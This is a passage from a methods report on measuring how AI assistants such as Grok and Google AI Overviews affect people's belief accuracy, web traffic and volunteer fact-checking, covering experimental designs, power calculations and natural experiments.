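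### How trust changes the effect of an answer

The belief change from each type of answer depends on how much people trust the assistant, and that trust depends partly on their experience with it. The decomposition treats the belief change as a fixed number.

In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content*, Møller, Pierri and colleagues (2026) had 917 people answer three rounds of questions about online videos on topics such as the 2025 robbery at the Louvre. Some had only the videos, while others could also ask an AI assistant. For one group, the assistant answered accurately for two rounds, then gave plausible but wrong answers in the third without warning.

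In that round, assistant users who hadn't watched the relevant part of the video answered only about 20% of questions correctly, compared with around 50% for people who hadn't watched it and had no assistant. Those who had watched it lost only 5 to 9 points. Average confidence stayed near 4.5 out of 5 in every group, so the misled people were about as sure of themselves as everyone else. The Brier score would penalise such confident errors heavily.

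Self-selection explains part of the gap between people who watched and people who didn't, since participants chose what to watch and the careful ones may have watched more. The experiment also can't show how much participants relied on the assistant because of its good record, since no group had an assistant that was deceptive from the start. Adding such a group would be an easy improvement.

If a good record increases trust, making an assistant more accurate won't reduce the harm from its errors proportionally. Suppose its error rate falls from 20% to 10%, but greater trust means each error moves belief by 16 points instead of 8. The average harm from errors is 1.6 points per answer in both cases. Correct answers would also be more persuasive, so the assistant would probably do more good overall, but each remaining error would do more harm to the person who received it.

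*Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes a Penn State study in which people trusted a chatbot more when it was more conversational, even when its information was wrong. Verification tools helped make them more sceptical.

In two experiments with 705 participants, chatbots that researchers had configured to take a political side changed people's trust in headlines even when the chatbot's politics clashed with their own. The chatbots reduced trust in false headlines equally well whether or not they seemed to share the participant's politics. When a chatbot confirmed a true headline that was far from the participant's own politics, trust rose less if the chatbot also seemed politically distant and more if it seemed moderate. Wrong and inconclusive answers also shifted trust, as they had in DeVerna and colleagues' experiment.

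An assistant with a partisan reputation may therefore lose influence mainly when it tells people that unwelcome news is true. Grok's fact-checks divided Republicans and Democrats in the survey experiment by Renault and colleagues, so the evaluator should estimate Grok's effect on beliefs separately for each party. Averaging over both could hide that one party gets most of the benefit.

### Carrying a laboratory effect over to a platform

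Before using any of these effects to predict what happens on a platform, an evaluator needs to know how the experiment differs from ordinary use. One difference is in the questions people ask. Costello and colleagues let people choose their own conspiracy theory, which is more realistic than assigning headlines, but few requests to Grok concern a theory that the user has spent years defending. An experiment could instead ask participants to bring a post they have recently wondered about, then randomly decide whether the assistant answers their question or they deal with it as they normally would. Fact-checkers would have to judge the posts without knowing which group each one came from.

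Experiments should use real answers from the assistant. Researchers can show participants a random sample of its public replies, keeping the errors and the original length and layout. A model told to persuade writes different answers from those users receive, and removing mistakes before the experiment biases the result in the assistant's favor. Because the sample includes errors, researchers have to tell participants afterwards which answers were wrong.

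Attention is harder to reproduce. Participants in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues had to complete only two turns of conversation but averaged seven, over about nine minutes. They were paid volunteers who had set time aside, and the researchers doubt that people would sustain such discussions elsewhere. A mock feed is closer to ordinary use because participants can scroll past a reply, as they would on X. Researchers who use a mock feed should average over everyone whose screen displayed the reply, not just those who stopped to read it.

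A reply's lasting effect across everyone shown it can be much smaller than its immediate effect on those who read it. Suppose a correct reply lowers belief in a false claim by 12 points among readers. If a third of the people shown the reply read it, the average effect on the whole group is 4 points. If 40% of that remains after a month, the lasting effect is 1.6 points. This could still be worthwhile for a reply with a million viewers, but an experiment sized to detect a 12-point effect would be far too small to detect it.

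Seeing many answers could make each new one more or less persuasive. The twentieth debunking of the same rumour probably adds little for someone who has seen the others. But a user who has received many good answers may believe the next one more readily, whether or not it is right. Researchers could measure both effects by giving people answers at the assistant's real error rate and tracking how their response to right and wrong answers changes over a few weeks.

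Studies differ widely on how long changes in belief last. The effect of the conspiracy conversations had not detectably faded after two months. Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of the effect on political opinions remained after one month. The AI fact-checking system that Churina and colleagues tested lost most of its advantage over unrelated news within ten days. These studies measured different kinds of belief, so averaging their results would make little sense. An evaluator needs to measure how long the effects of the assistant's own answers last.

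All three results show how quickly the effects of answers fade when those answers were mostly accurate or, in the political experiments, at least not deliberately false. Much less is known about how long the effects of a wrong answer last, because researchers who mislead participants must correct them before they leave. An evaluator who assumes that false beliefs fade as fast as true ones should therefore also report what the result would be if false beliefs faded more slowly.

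## Randomising access to the assistant

In survey experiments, evaluators have to guess how often users would ask the assistant, what they would have looked up otherwise and how much they would forget. Randomising access removes much of this guesswork, because people carry on as normal with or without the assistant and researchers test their beliefs some weeks later. Outside researchers can randomise access with a browser extension or financial incentives. Withholding the feature inside the product, or from whole communities, requires the platform's cooperation.

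### Hiding the feature with a browser extension

A browser extension can change what a web page displays without help from the company that runs the page. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, used one to study AI Overviews. They used Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, to recruit 1,065 Americans who used Google in Chrome on a desktop computer, and followed each for two weeks in January and February 2026. The extension recorded everyone's searches and clicks. It changed nothing for 396 people. It removed every AI Overview for another 374 and moved the other results up to fill the gap. It sent the remaining 295 to AI Mode, Google's conversational search, whenever they searched.

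The extension could detect when Google had prepared an overview, even when the extension hid it from the user. Agarwal and Sen could therefore compare the same kinds of search in both groups, which Pew could not do by comparing searches with and without summaries. PPC Land, a marketing trade publication, gives the figures from the latest revision, dated 17 June 2026. Google prepared overviews for about 41% of searches. On those searches, people made an average of 0.37 clicks on organic (unpaid) results when they saw the overview and 0.62 when the extension hid it. The share of searches that ended without a visit to any outside website was 73% with the overview and 54% without it.

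Agarwal (2026) reports in *The Impact of Google AI Overviews on Publisher Traffic and User Experience* that overviews reduced organic clicks by 39.8% and increased zero-click searches by 34.5%, both in relative terms. Some articles quote slightly different numbers for the same experiment because the April draft had 38% and 33%.

The result looks solid. When Google had prepared no overview for a search, the two groups clicked about equally often, as expected if the overviews were the only difference between them. Over 95% of participants in both groups noticed no change to their search page or weren't sure. Sen told Seufert in *Quantifying the impact of AI Overviews on outbound clicks* that about 60% of participants kept the extension after the two weeks, and that when the researchers swapped the groups, people again clicked more when the overviews were hidden. The direction of the effect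 also matches the estimated loss of traffic to Wikipedia.

The 39.8% applies only to searches with an overview. Across all searches, the April draft reports 0.52 clicks per search with the normal page and 0.64 with overviews hidden, a loss of about 19%. Agarwal and Sen also found no significant change in how many searches people made, but that estimate is less precise. People averaged 98 searches in two weeks, and the 95% interval for the effect of hiding overviews runs from about 22 fewer searches to 12 more.

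The two groups gave almost identical ratings of their satisfaction with Google, the quality of the information and the ease of finding it. The survey can't support the conclusion in Radsch's *No Cure Without Evidence?* (2026) that the overviews give users nothing. Agarwal told Seufert that people asked after two weeks might not remember a small gain in convenience, and a person can be just as satisfied with a wrong answer as with a right one.

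Agarwal and Sen's registered plan, *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior* (2026), lists clicks, scrolling and time spent as the main measures. They did not report belief accuracy as an outcome. The experiment is strong evidence of displacement, since people visited fewer sources, but it does not show whether they ended up knowing less.

Another field experiment on Google Search, run by Stephanie Wang and colleagues with 1,100 participants and summarised by Lazuk (2026) in *Examining New Research*, has the same gap. Removing the AI features raised the click-through rate by 8.8 percentage points, while showing only AI Mode lowered it by 18.8 points and reduced trust in information found on Google. Lower trust could mean that people were worse served, or that they had become sensibly cautious about answers that were sometimes wrong. Only a test of their beliefs could distinguish these explanations.

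### Adding a claims quiz

Researchers could add such a test to the same design fairly cheaply. Participants would rate one set of claims before being assigned to groups and, at the end, another set drawn from claims that circulated during the two weeks. The researchers would then compare the groups' Brier scores and discernment.

A general quiz of this kind would mostly cover things that participants never searched for. Researchers could run a sharper test by using the extension's records to ask participants about their own searches. Suppose a participant searches for whether a new tax applies to pensions, and Google prepares an overview. Three days later, the researchers ask her how likely it is that the tax applies. They can do this in both groups because the extension records that Google prepared an overview, whether or not she saw it. Fact-checkers would write each question from the search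 alone, without knowing her group. Researchers would still need the general quiz to detect changes in unaided judgement.

The extension worked only in desktop Chrome, so a participant whose overviews were hidden on her computer could still read them on her phone. That doesn't affect the count of desktop clicks, but it could change the beliefs that the quiz measures. If people in the hidden group saw half as many overviews as usual instead of none, the difference in quiz scores would be roughly half the full effect.

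The researchers should also send the quiz to everyone they assigned, including people who removed the extension, because those who leave may differ from those who stay. Many people in the AI Mode group uninstalled the extension or installed another one that forced Google to show plain web results, while the other two groups dropped out at similar, lower rates. Those who stayed in the AI Mode group rated their satisfaction and the quality of the information more than a point lower, on a five-point scale, than people with the normal page. The average for the whole group was probably even lower, because the people who disliked AI Mode most had the most reason to leave. Agarwal and Sen therefore treat this group's results as exploratory.

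Such dropout could make a useless assistant appear to raise quiz scores. Suppose 100 people get AI Mode and it has no effect on what they know. Sixty stay in the study and 70% of them answer correctly, while 50% of the 40 who leave would have done so. The whole group would score 62%, the same as the comparison group, but researchers who tested only those who stayed would report a gain of 8 percentage points.

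### Paying or encouraging people

Extensions can't reach an assistant inside a phone app such as WhatsApp. Researchers can instead pay people to avoid the assistant, or encourage people who don't use it to start. Some will ignore the request, and some in the comparison group will avoid or start using the assistant without being asked, so group assignment no longer determines who uses it.

Suppose researchers send a random half of 10,000 X users a short guide to asking Grok about doubtful posts. In the following month, 30% of those who got the guide use Grok, compared with 10% of those who didn't. On a quiz, the first group gets 61% of claims right and the second 60%. The intention-to-treat effect is the plain difference between the groups, 1 point, and it describes what sending the guide achieves. Only 20% of people changed their behaviour because of the guide, though. If the whole difference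 comes from them, the effect on them is much larger:

Effect on compliers = intention-to-treat effect ÷ difference in use = 1 ÷ (0.30 − 0.10) = 5 points

Compliers are people who use the assistant if encouraged and not otherwise. Comparing the 30% who used Grok with the 70% who didn't would not give this figure, because people chose for themselves whether to use it.

Angrist, Imbens and Rubin set out the conditions for this calculation in *Identification of Causal Effects Using Instrumental Variables* (1996). The encouragement must change beliefs only by changing people's use of the assistant. A guide headed "Don't get fooled: ask Grok" could fail this condition, because it might make readers more suspicious even if they never asked Grok anything. The encouragement also mustn't put off anyone who would otherwise have used the assistant. Finally, one person's encouragement mustn't affect another's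 beliefs, a condition that is doubtful when Grok's replies are public.

Even when the conditions hold, the 5 points apply only to people whom a guide can persuade to try Grok. The effect may be larger or smaller for the 10% who were using it anyway. To measure it for them, researchers would have to pay current users to stop and then record what they used instead. If most switched to ChatGPT, the study would mostly be comparing Grok with ChatGPT.

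Researchers have already paid people to give up whole platforms. *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment that paid Americans to deactivate Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. Their knowledge of recent news fell by about 0.19 standard deviations compared with people who kept their accounts. *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger study of 19,857 Facebook users, run before that election. Leaving Facebook for six weeks had no significant effect on an overall index of knowledge. Secondary analyses suggested that people who left knew less about general news but may also have believed less online misinformation.

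A study in Brazil separated exposure from belief more clearly. In *Misinformation Exposure Beyond Traditional Feeds* (2025), Ventura, Majumdar and colleagues had some WhatsApp users avoid multimedia, such as photos and videos, in the weeks before the 2022 presidential election. These users saw significantly fewer of the false rumours then circulating, but their beliefs did not become significantly more accurate.

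So people can see fewer falsehoods without their beliefs becoming more accurate. They may not have believed most of the rumours, or may have heard them from friends anyway, and people who give up a platform also miss accurate news. The same could happen with an assistant. If X showed that Grok had halved the number of false posts in people's feeds, it would still need to test what those people believed.

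Researchers can also supply the assistant themselves. Velez (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first group's chatbot covertly argued against the participant's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second group had an ordinary chatbot, and the third had an ordinary chatbot followed by one openly persuasive conversation. The covert arguments had little effect on participants' political views over the eight weeks. The study measured opinions rather than accuracy, but it suggests that researchers should be careful about predicting the effects of everyday use from conversations people are paid to have.

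### Withholding the feature from some users

A platform can avoid most problems with compliance by switching the assistant off for a random group of users, known as a holdout. The Washington Post ran such a test before launching AI answers in its search. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analyses the records of 37,561 readers over 38 days in autumn 2024. The newspaper assigned readers to one of two groups when they first searched its site. Above the normal results, 10,922 readers saw an AI answer that cited up to five articles, while the other 26,639 saw only the normal results.

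Readers with AI answers searched 29% more often and consumed 82% more information, if an answer counts as consumed as soon as it appears on the page. If only the articles people opened are counted, the increase was 6%. The share of readers who encountered at least one of the most widely read topics rose from 36.9% to 55.4% when the answers are counted, but fell to 35.1% when they are not. Nearly all of the apparent benefit therefore depends on whether people read and understood the answers, which Lee and colleagues acknowledge they can't tell from the records.

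The newspaper identified readers by browser cookie, so someone who used both a phone and a laptop could have been in both groups. That would tend to shrink any difference between the groups. The groups also differed slightly before their first search, by more than chance would explain, although adjusting for this barely changed the results. A company planning a holdout to measure beliefs could avoid putting the same account in both groups by randomising logged-in accounts instead of cookies. It could then invite a random sample of accounts from each group to take the same claims quiz.

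### When users affect one another

A holdout suits private answers, which only the person who searched can see. On X, the answers are public, and people outside the experiment keep prompting new ones. If X stopped a random 1% of users from tagging Grok, those users could still read Grok's replies to everyone else, people who post rumours would still expect somebody to check them, and any volunteers who gave up on Community Notes because of Grok would still be gone. These effects reach both groups equally, so they cancel out, and the comparison measures only the benefit of being able to ask Grok when almost everyone else on the platform can too.

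X could also hide Grok's replies from the holdout, and outside researchers could do the same on desktop computers with a browser extension. The comparison would then include the effect of reading Grok's replies to other people. Hiding the replies still wouldn't restore the missing notes or change what other people post.

To capture those effects, researchers have to assign whole communities, so that some run with the assistant and others without it. In *Toward Causal Inference with Interference* (2008), Hudgens and Halloran describe a two-stage version that also shows where an effect comes from. Researchers first randomly choose what share of each community will get the treatment, then randomly choose which people within it do. This invented example shows the share of claims that users judge correctly:

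| Share of the community offered the assistant | Users not offered it | Users offered it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | |
| Half | 57% | 61% |
| All | | 58% |

In communities where half the users have the assistant, those users score 4 points higher on accuracy than their neighbours. A company that randomised individuals would report this as a success. But the neighbours score 3 points lower than people in communities without the assistant, perhaps because volunteers there have stopped writing corrections. When everyone has the assistant, accuracy is 2 points lower than when nobody does. This 2-point loss, rather than the 4-point gain, is the relevant figure for deciding whether the platform should have the assistant.

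Economists have found this kind of displacement in practice. Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2013), in *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?*, studied a French programme that helped young jobseekers find work. They randomly varied the share of young jobseekers who received help in each of 235 areas. Participants found jobs faster, but partly at the expense of jobseekers who had not received help.

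X has no natural equivalent of a local labour market. *Graph Cluster Randomization* (2013), by Ugander, Karrer and colleagues, proposes dividing a social network into clusters of closely connected users and assigning each cluster as a unit, so that most of a person's contacts have the same version of the platform as they do. Some contact between clusters will remain, especially through viral posts, which seem likely to carry the most widely read Grok replies. Countries or language communities have less contact with one another, but there are few of them, and they differ in many other ways.

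### AI messages in small networks

Nobody appears to have published a two-stage experiment on a large platform's assistant, but *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (Proma, Pate and colleagues, 2025) reports a related experiment on a small scale. Around the 2024 US election, 1,265 people took part in live sessions of 10 to 28 participants. In each of three rounds, participants rated their belief in a political statement on a five-point scale and gave a reason. Those in the control condition then saw three other people's responses, while those in the treatment condition saw two, plus a message from a bot that tailored its argument to them. Everyone could then revise their rating. Finally, they saw six responses and chose three of the respondents to follow, which affected whose responses they saw later.

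Ratings moved towards the truth by an average of 0.35 points with the bot and 0.10 points without it. One table in the paper has the labels reversed, but the text and figures both show the larger movement with the bot. The published confidence intervals appear to treat participants as independent, although people in the same session saw one another's answers. The difference is large enough that it would probably remain after correcting for this.

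The researchers had told the bot whether each statement was true, and it drew on a database of more than 70,000 news articles. The result therefore shows what an assistant could do if it always supported the correct answer. It also provides little evidence about how accuracy spreads between people. Participants revised their ratings after seeing what others had thought before any bot commented on that statement. Everyone in the treatment condition also had a bot, so there were no neighbours without one for comparison.

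Proma and colleagues also measured a more unusual outcome, whom participants followed. About 70% of participants with a bot followed it at least once, and over half of those followed it in all three rounds. The researchers also report that these participants followed humans who were more accurate. On a scale from 0 (most accurate) to 4 (least accurate), the people they followed averaged 1.55, compared with 2.02 in the control condition.

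This comparison probably exaggerates the difference. The researchers removed the bot from each person's list of followed accounts to keep its accuracy out of the average. If the list had no bot, they removed the most accurate human instead. Suppose everyone chooses at random among three humans who score 1, 2 and 3, where 1 is the most accurate. Someone in the control condition who follows all three is left with 2 and 3 after the removal, an average of 2.5. Someone who follows the bot and two of the humans keeps both humans, who score 2 on average. The method would therefore produce a gap of half a point even if nobody sought out accurate people, and the reported gap is 0.46. A fairer test would compare how often participants chose each of the humans they were offered.

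### How many people it takes

Effects across a whole platform are hard to detect because most people rarely use the assistant. For a standard experiment with two equal groups, the number of people needed in each is approximately:

n = 15.7 ÷ d²

Here d is the average effect in standard deviations of the belief score. The constant gives an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level. If an assistant improves the beliefs of its users by 0.20 standard deviations and does nothing for anyone else, the average effect depends on how many people use it:

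| Share of people who use the assistant | Average effect | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.20 | about 390 |
| 50% | 0.10 | about 1,600 |
| 25% | 0.05 | about 6,300 |
| 5% | 0.01 | about 157,000 |

Because the formula squares the effect, cutting the share of users to a twentieth multiplies the required number of participants by 400. Similarly, if encouragement such as a guide changes the behaviour of only one person in five, the study needs 25 times as many participants as it would if everyone complied.

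For the same reason, an experiment can be large enough to detect a change in clicks but too small to detect a change in beliefs. Agarwal and Sen calculated that they needed about 125 people per group to detect a five-point change in clicks on searches with overviews. They had nearly 400 per group, and with that many a general quiz could have reliably detected a difference of about 0.20 standard deviations, but not one much smaller.

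Assigning whole communities raises the numbers further, since people in the same community tend to hold similar beliefs and each extra person adds less information. The sample has to grow by this factor:

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

In this formula, m is the number of people tested in each community, and ρ, the intraclass correlation, is the share of the variation in scores that lies between communities. With 100 people per community and a correlation of 0.02, the factor is 1 + 99 × 0.02 = 2.98. Detecting an average effect of 0.01 would then require about 468,000 people in each group, spread over about 4,700 communities. Detecting an effect of 0.05 would require about 18,700 people in each group, spread over 187 communities.

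Testing more people in each region soon stops helping. With a correlation of 0.02, a region provides no more information than 50 independent people would, even if a million people in it take the quiz. Detecting an effect of 0.05 would therefore require at least 126 regions in each group. A platform that randomised the 50 US states could detect only much larger effects, unless adjusting for earlier scores greatly reduced the differences between states.

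Adjusting for earlier scores also helps in individual experiments, roughly halving the number of participants needed if scores before and after have a correlation of 0.7. Researchers can reduce the number much further by recruiting people who already use the assistant and withdrawing it from some of them at random. They must identify these users before assigning them to groups, because the assignment affects who uses the assistant afterwards. About 390 users per group would be enough to detect the 0.20 effect, and multiplying the result by 5% gives the average of 0.01 for the whole platform. But this multiplication is valid only if the other 95% are unaffected. If the assistant replies publicly, many of them are bystanders, and researchers can include the effect on them only by testing them too.

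## Using rollouts, outages and withdrawals as natural experiments

Few evaluators can persuade a platform to withhold its assistant from randomly chosen regions, and nobody can randomise a launch that has already happened. But companies often extend, redesign or withdraw assistants on dates users didn't choose, and sometimes an assistant stops working. Researchers can treat such a change as a natural experiment, comparing what happened afterwards with an estimate of what would have happened without it. Because access wasn't assigned at random, the accuracy of the result depends on that estimate.

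Researchers have used natural experiments to study how AI features affect web traffic and volunteer fact-checking. No published study appears to have used one to measure how a built-in assistant affects the accuracy of people's beliefs.

### Estimating what would have happened anyway

Three common methods can give different answers from the same data. In this invented example, people in three countries take a monthly survey in which they judge claims from that month's news. Country A gets an assistant on 1 July, and the other two don't.

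| Claims judged correctly | April | May | June | July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 60% | 61% | 62% | 62% |
| Country B | 55% | 55% | 55% | 53% |
| Country C | 65% | 67% | 69% | 69% |

An interrupted time series uses only Country A's own past. Its score had risen by 1 point a month, so a researcher would project 63% for July. The actual score was 62%, so the assistant seems to have lowered it by 1 point. This method assumes that the earlier trend would have continued and that nothing else affected the July scores. But something else seems to have affected them, because both other countries scored 2 points below their own trends, perhaps because July's claims were harder.

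Difference-in-differences removes such shared shocks by subtracting the change in a comparison group. From June to July, Country A's score stayed the same and Country B's fell by 2 points, so the estimated effect is 0 − (−2), a gain of 2 points. The method assumes parallel trends, meaning that both countries' scores would have changed by the same amount without the assistant. That assumption looks wrong here, because Country A had already been gaining a point a month on Country B.

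A synthetic control is a weighted average of comparison groups that matches the treated group's history. An equal mix of Countries B and C matches Country A's scores of 60%, 61% and 62% from April to June. In July the mix scores 61% and Country A scores 62%, so the estimated effect is a gain of 1 point. The method assumes that the mix would have kept matching Country A. This is more believable after three years of close agreement than after three months, because with enough countries to choose from, a researcher can nearly always find a mix that fits a short history by luck.

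In this example, harder claims lowered every July score by 2 points and the assistant raised Country A's by 1, so the synthetic control gives the right answer and the other two methods don't. A real researcher wouldn't know the true effect, but some checks can expose a bad comparison. Plotting the earlier scores would show that Countries A and B were already diverging. The researcher could also try a placebo date, such as pretending that the assistant arrived on 1 June. Difference-in-differences with Country B then gives a gain of 1 point, even though the assistant hadn't yet arrived.

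Researchers can also look at an outcome that the change shouldn't affect. AI Overviews might stop people clicking through from Google to a newspaper, but there is no obvious reason they would deter readers who type in its address. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) reports that after Google introduced the feature in May 2024, publishers' visits from search fell, but their direct visits kept falling too. Some of the fall in search traffic may therefore have had other causes. Google also updated its ranking algorithm that August, so a simple before-and-after comparison would mix the effects of the two changes.

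Passing these checks doesn't prove that a comparison is sound, because the earlier data can't show whether something else happened on launch day. Small disturbances matter most when the effect is small. Simulations in *Network Effects in Randomized Experiments* (2026) show that a slight drift in how much people post can badly distort a before-and-after estimate of a feature's effect. If a feature raises posting by 2% just as the holidays lower it by 1%, the researcher measures a rise of only about 1%, half the true effect. An assistant's average effect on beliefs across a platform is probably small too, so an evaluator should be wary of any design without a comparison group.

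### AI Overviews and visits to Wikipedia

Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan used difference-in-differences to estimate that AI Overviews cut traffic to English Wikipedia articles by about 15%. They compared 52,262 English articles with the versions of those articles in Portuguese, Japanese, Indonesian and Hindi, for a total of 161,382 article-language pairs. Their data cover the 146 days before 22 March 2024, when Google began testing overviews in the United States, and the 146 days from that date. The data end the day before Google launched the feature in Brazil, Japan, Indonesia and India. Page-view data don't show where readers live, so they used an article's language as a rough guide to whether its readers could see overviews.

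Their summary statistics give the average daily views per article, from which it is easy to calculate the changes:

| Language | Before | After | Change in views | Change in % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1,458.4 | 1,216.2 | −242.3 | −16.6% |
| Portuguese | 101.7 | 92.0 | −9.8 | −9.6% |
| Japanese | 261.9 | 238.8 | −23.1 | −8.8% |
| Indonesian | 71.9 | 52.5 | −19.4 | −27.0% |
| Hindi | 116.7 | 72.0 | −44.7 | −38.3% |

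English articles lost far more views than articles in the comparison languages. After subtracting the losses in those languages, Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan estimate that AI Overviews reduced each English article's traffic by about 221 views a day, or 15% of its earlier average. But in percentage terms, English traffic fell more than Portuguese and Japanese traffic and much less than Indonesian and Hindi traffic. A researcher who worked in percentages and compared English only with Hindi would conclude that AI Overviews had increased English traffic.

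The two scales give different results because they assume different losses for English articles without AI Overviews. The average comparison article lost about 21 views a day, or about 13.5% of its traffic, when each language is weighted by its number of articles. Working in views assumes that English articles would also have lost 21 views a day, which is 1.4% of their traffic. If they would have lost 13.5% instead, that accounts for about 197 of the 242 daily views they lost, and only the other 45 could be attributed to AI Overviews.

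Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan measure effects in views rather than percentages partly because page views are linked to publishers' revenue. Another reason is that an average of percentage changes gives a lot of influence to little-read articles, even though their figures are noisy and overviews may not have affected them. They also cite research showing that logarithms, a common way to study percentage changes, can reverse the sign of an effect when one group is much larger than the other.

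These are good reasons not to average percentage changes across articles. But an article with 1,458 daily views and one with 100 probably wouldn't lose the same number of views when, for example, schools close for the summer. A researcher can instead estimate the proportional change in total traffic and convert the answer into views. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan ran such a model as a check and estimated a loss of 3.5%. Another check, which used logarithms but gave popular articles more weight, produced an estimate of 8.1%.

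The stated explanation for the 3.5% is that this model gives less weight to the most popular articles. But the averages in the table give almost the same figure. English articles kept 83.4% of their views and the comparison articles kept 86.5%, a relative loss of about 3.6%. The gap between 3.5% and 15% therefore seems to come mainly from the assumption about how many views English articles would have lost anyway.

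Most of the other checks rely on the same assumption as the main estimate, so they can't test it. Setting the start date at the full US launch in May gives a loss of 16% to 17%, and using weekly data gives 14.8%. Restricting the sample to 5,187 articles that had been among the most read in both English and a comparison language gives about 20%.

The check on earlier trends is less reassuring than the paper suggests. Before the launch, daily views of English articles were already falling by about half a view each day relative to the others. This trend was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.068), but if it had continued, it would explain about 73 of the 221 views lost, since the midpoints of the two periods are 146 days apart. A separate test found a similar trend in the opposite direction, also not significant, so it isn't clear which way to correct the estimate. When Khosravi and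 Yoganarasimhan measured changes from a single reference day instead of the whole earlier period, the average loss was 58 views, or 4%.

Other problems probably make the estimate too low. Many readers of English Wikipedia live outside the United States, and Google at first showed overviews to only some Americans. The loss among people who could see overviews would therefore be larger than the average. Agarwal and Sen's randomised experiment also found that overviews reduce clicks. There is little doubt about the direction of the effect, but its size could be from about 3.5% to 15%, or more among people who saw overviews.

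People who visit Wikipedia less aren't necessarily worse informed. English traffic fell most for articles on culture (19.6%) and least for those on science and technology (7.4%), although these are before-and-after changes that don't account for traffic in the other languages. If most of the lost visits were quick checks of facts like an actor's age, readers who got the right answer from the overview lost very little.

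### Whether Grok displaced Community Notes

Zhou and Hou's evidence that Grok displaced Community Notes relies on projecting forward the trend from the three months before Grok's launch in March 2025, so it has the weaknesses of an interrupted time series. Those months included Christmas and the start of Donald Trump's second term. If political news made January and February unusually busy, activity would have dropped in the spring even without Grok, and projecting the trend from those busy months would have made the drop look larger.

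Community Notes already had problems before users could tag Grok. Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford analysed the full public record of notes in *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025). The share of notes that raters found helpful had been falling since May 2024, ten months before the launch. The number of people writing at least one note a month had levelled off at about 40,000 by the second half of 2024.

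A smaller share of new writers were staying, too. Of those who wrote their first note in the second half of 2023, 40% were still contributing a year later, compared with 34% of those who started in the first half of 2024 and 31% of those who started in the second half. Grok could still have sped up a decline that had already begun, because the last two groups reached their first anniversary partly or wholly after its launch.

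Renault and colleagues also noticed a substantial drop in proposed notes after Grok arrived, and they speculate that AI fact-checks may replace notes. Indicator quotes their caveat that the paper "does not provide evidence of a causal effect".

Later changes on X can't explain a fall in the spring of 2025, but they complicate comparisons over a longer period. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* counts 93 notes by AI writers in September 2025 and 8,109 in February 2026. Human writers produced a fairly steady 54,000 to 70,000 notes a month over the same period, so R Street Institute infers that the AI writers weren't displacing people. That is possible, but the number of human notes might have grown without the AI writers.

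These figures make a collapse unlikely. Together with the total in Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues' data, they imply that people wrote about 59,000 notes a month between September 2025 and March 2026. The average for all notes in the other months from January 2024 to May 2026 was about 65,000. The difference is modest, and because those other months include some before Grok and some after, we can infer little about Grok's part in it.

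The evidence that Grok and the volunteers work alongside each other is no stronger. Bobek and colleagues describe Grok as complementing Community Notes, but their data begin on the day users could first tag Grok, so they couldn't have seen whether the total number of notes fell from its earlier level.

Among posts with both a request to Grok and at least one note, Wack and Warren found that the first note came before the first request 45.5% of the time, and the median note came half an hour after the request. Volunteers were still writing notes on posts that other people were asking Grok about, but these figures also can't show how many had stopped.

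Similar studies of other communities show that an AI system doesn't always displace people who help one another. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) compared Reddit communities where people ask for information with control communities. After ChatGPT's launch, monthly posts in the first group rose by an estimated 5.1% relative to the controls (95% interval: −3.4% to +13.5%). Earlier research had found a 25% fall on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions. Grok's effect on Community Notes therefore has to be measured directly.

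A comparison group inside Community Notes would help show whether Grok displaced volunteers. R Street Institute found that human writers often use notes to flag cryptocurrency scams. If few users ask Grok about such scams, volunteers who specialised in them before March 2025 had less reason to stop writing than volunteers who specialised in political claims. Researchers could compare how much each group wrote before and after the launch, and repeat the comparison around a placebo date in 2024. If only the political specialists wrote less after the launch, that would be much better evidence of displacement than a fall in the total number of notes. It seems plausible that Grok discouraged some volunteers, but nobody yet has a reliable estimate of how many.

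### Two answers about whether notes work

Research on Community Notes shows that a feature can have a large effect on the posts it reaches and no visible effect when it launches. In *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?*, Chuai, Tian and colleagues (2024) studied the extension of notes to all US users on 6 October 2022 and to the rest of the world on 11 December. They compared misleading posts whose critical notes raters had found helpful with posts that had critical notes but none rated helpful.

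After the US rollout, posts in the first group received 35.5% fewer retweets than the comparison predicted. As a placebo test, the researchers compared the same control group with posts that volunteers had marked as not misleading, which never display a note. Retweets of these posts fell by 39.5%. Displayed notes can't have caused that fall, so they may not have caused the drop in the first group either.

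Chuai and colleagues found no significant effect when they compared the misleading posts directly with the accurate ones. Their estimate works out at 17% fewer retweets, but the 95% interval runs from 41% fewer to 17% more, so the result doesn't rule out an effect. They also found no significant difference between posts whose notes scored just above the threshold for display and those whose notes scored just below it.

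Elon Musk bought the company three weeks after the US rollout, which could have distorted the comparison, but adjusting for the takeover barely changed the results. A change in which posts volunteers checked mattered more. Engagement with fact-checked posts fell sharply after the worldwide launch, whether or not the posts were misleading. The fall disappeared when the researchers looked only at authors whose posts had received notes both before and after the launch, so volunteers had apparently started checking posts by less popular authors. A study of Grok could have the same problem if users start asking about different kinds of posts.

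Another team reached a more favourable conclusion after tracking 40,074 posts for which volunteers had proposed notes. They used synthetic controls to estimate how each post would have spread without a note, and found that engagement and sharing fell sharply once X attached one.

Both findings can be right, because notes usually arrive late. In Chuai and colleagues' data, the average delay between a post and its displayed note was 2.85 days during the US phase and 2.23 days once the programme was worldwide. The shortest delay was 80 minutes, which is about how long a typical post takes to get half of its views, according to earlier research.

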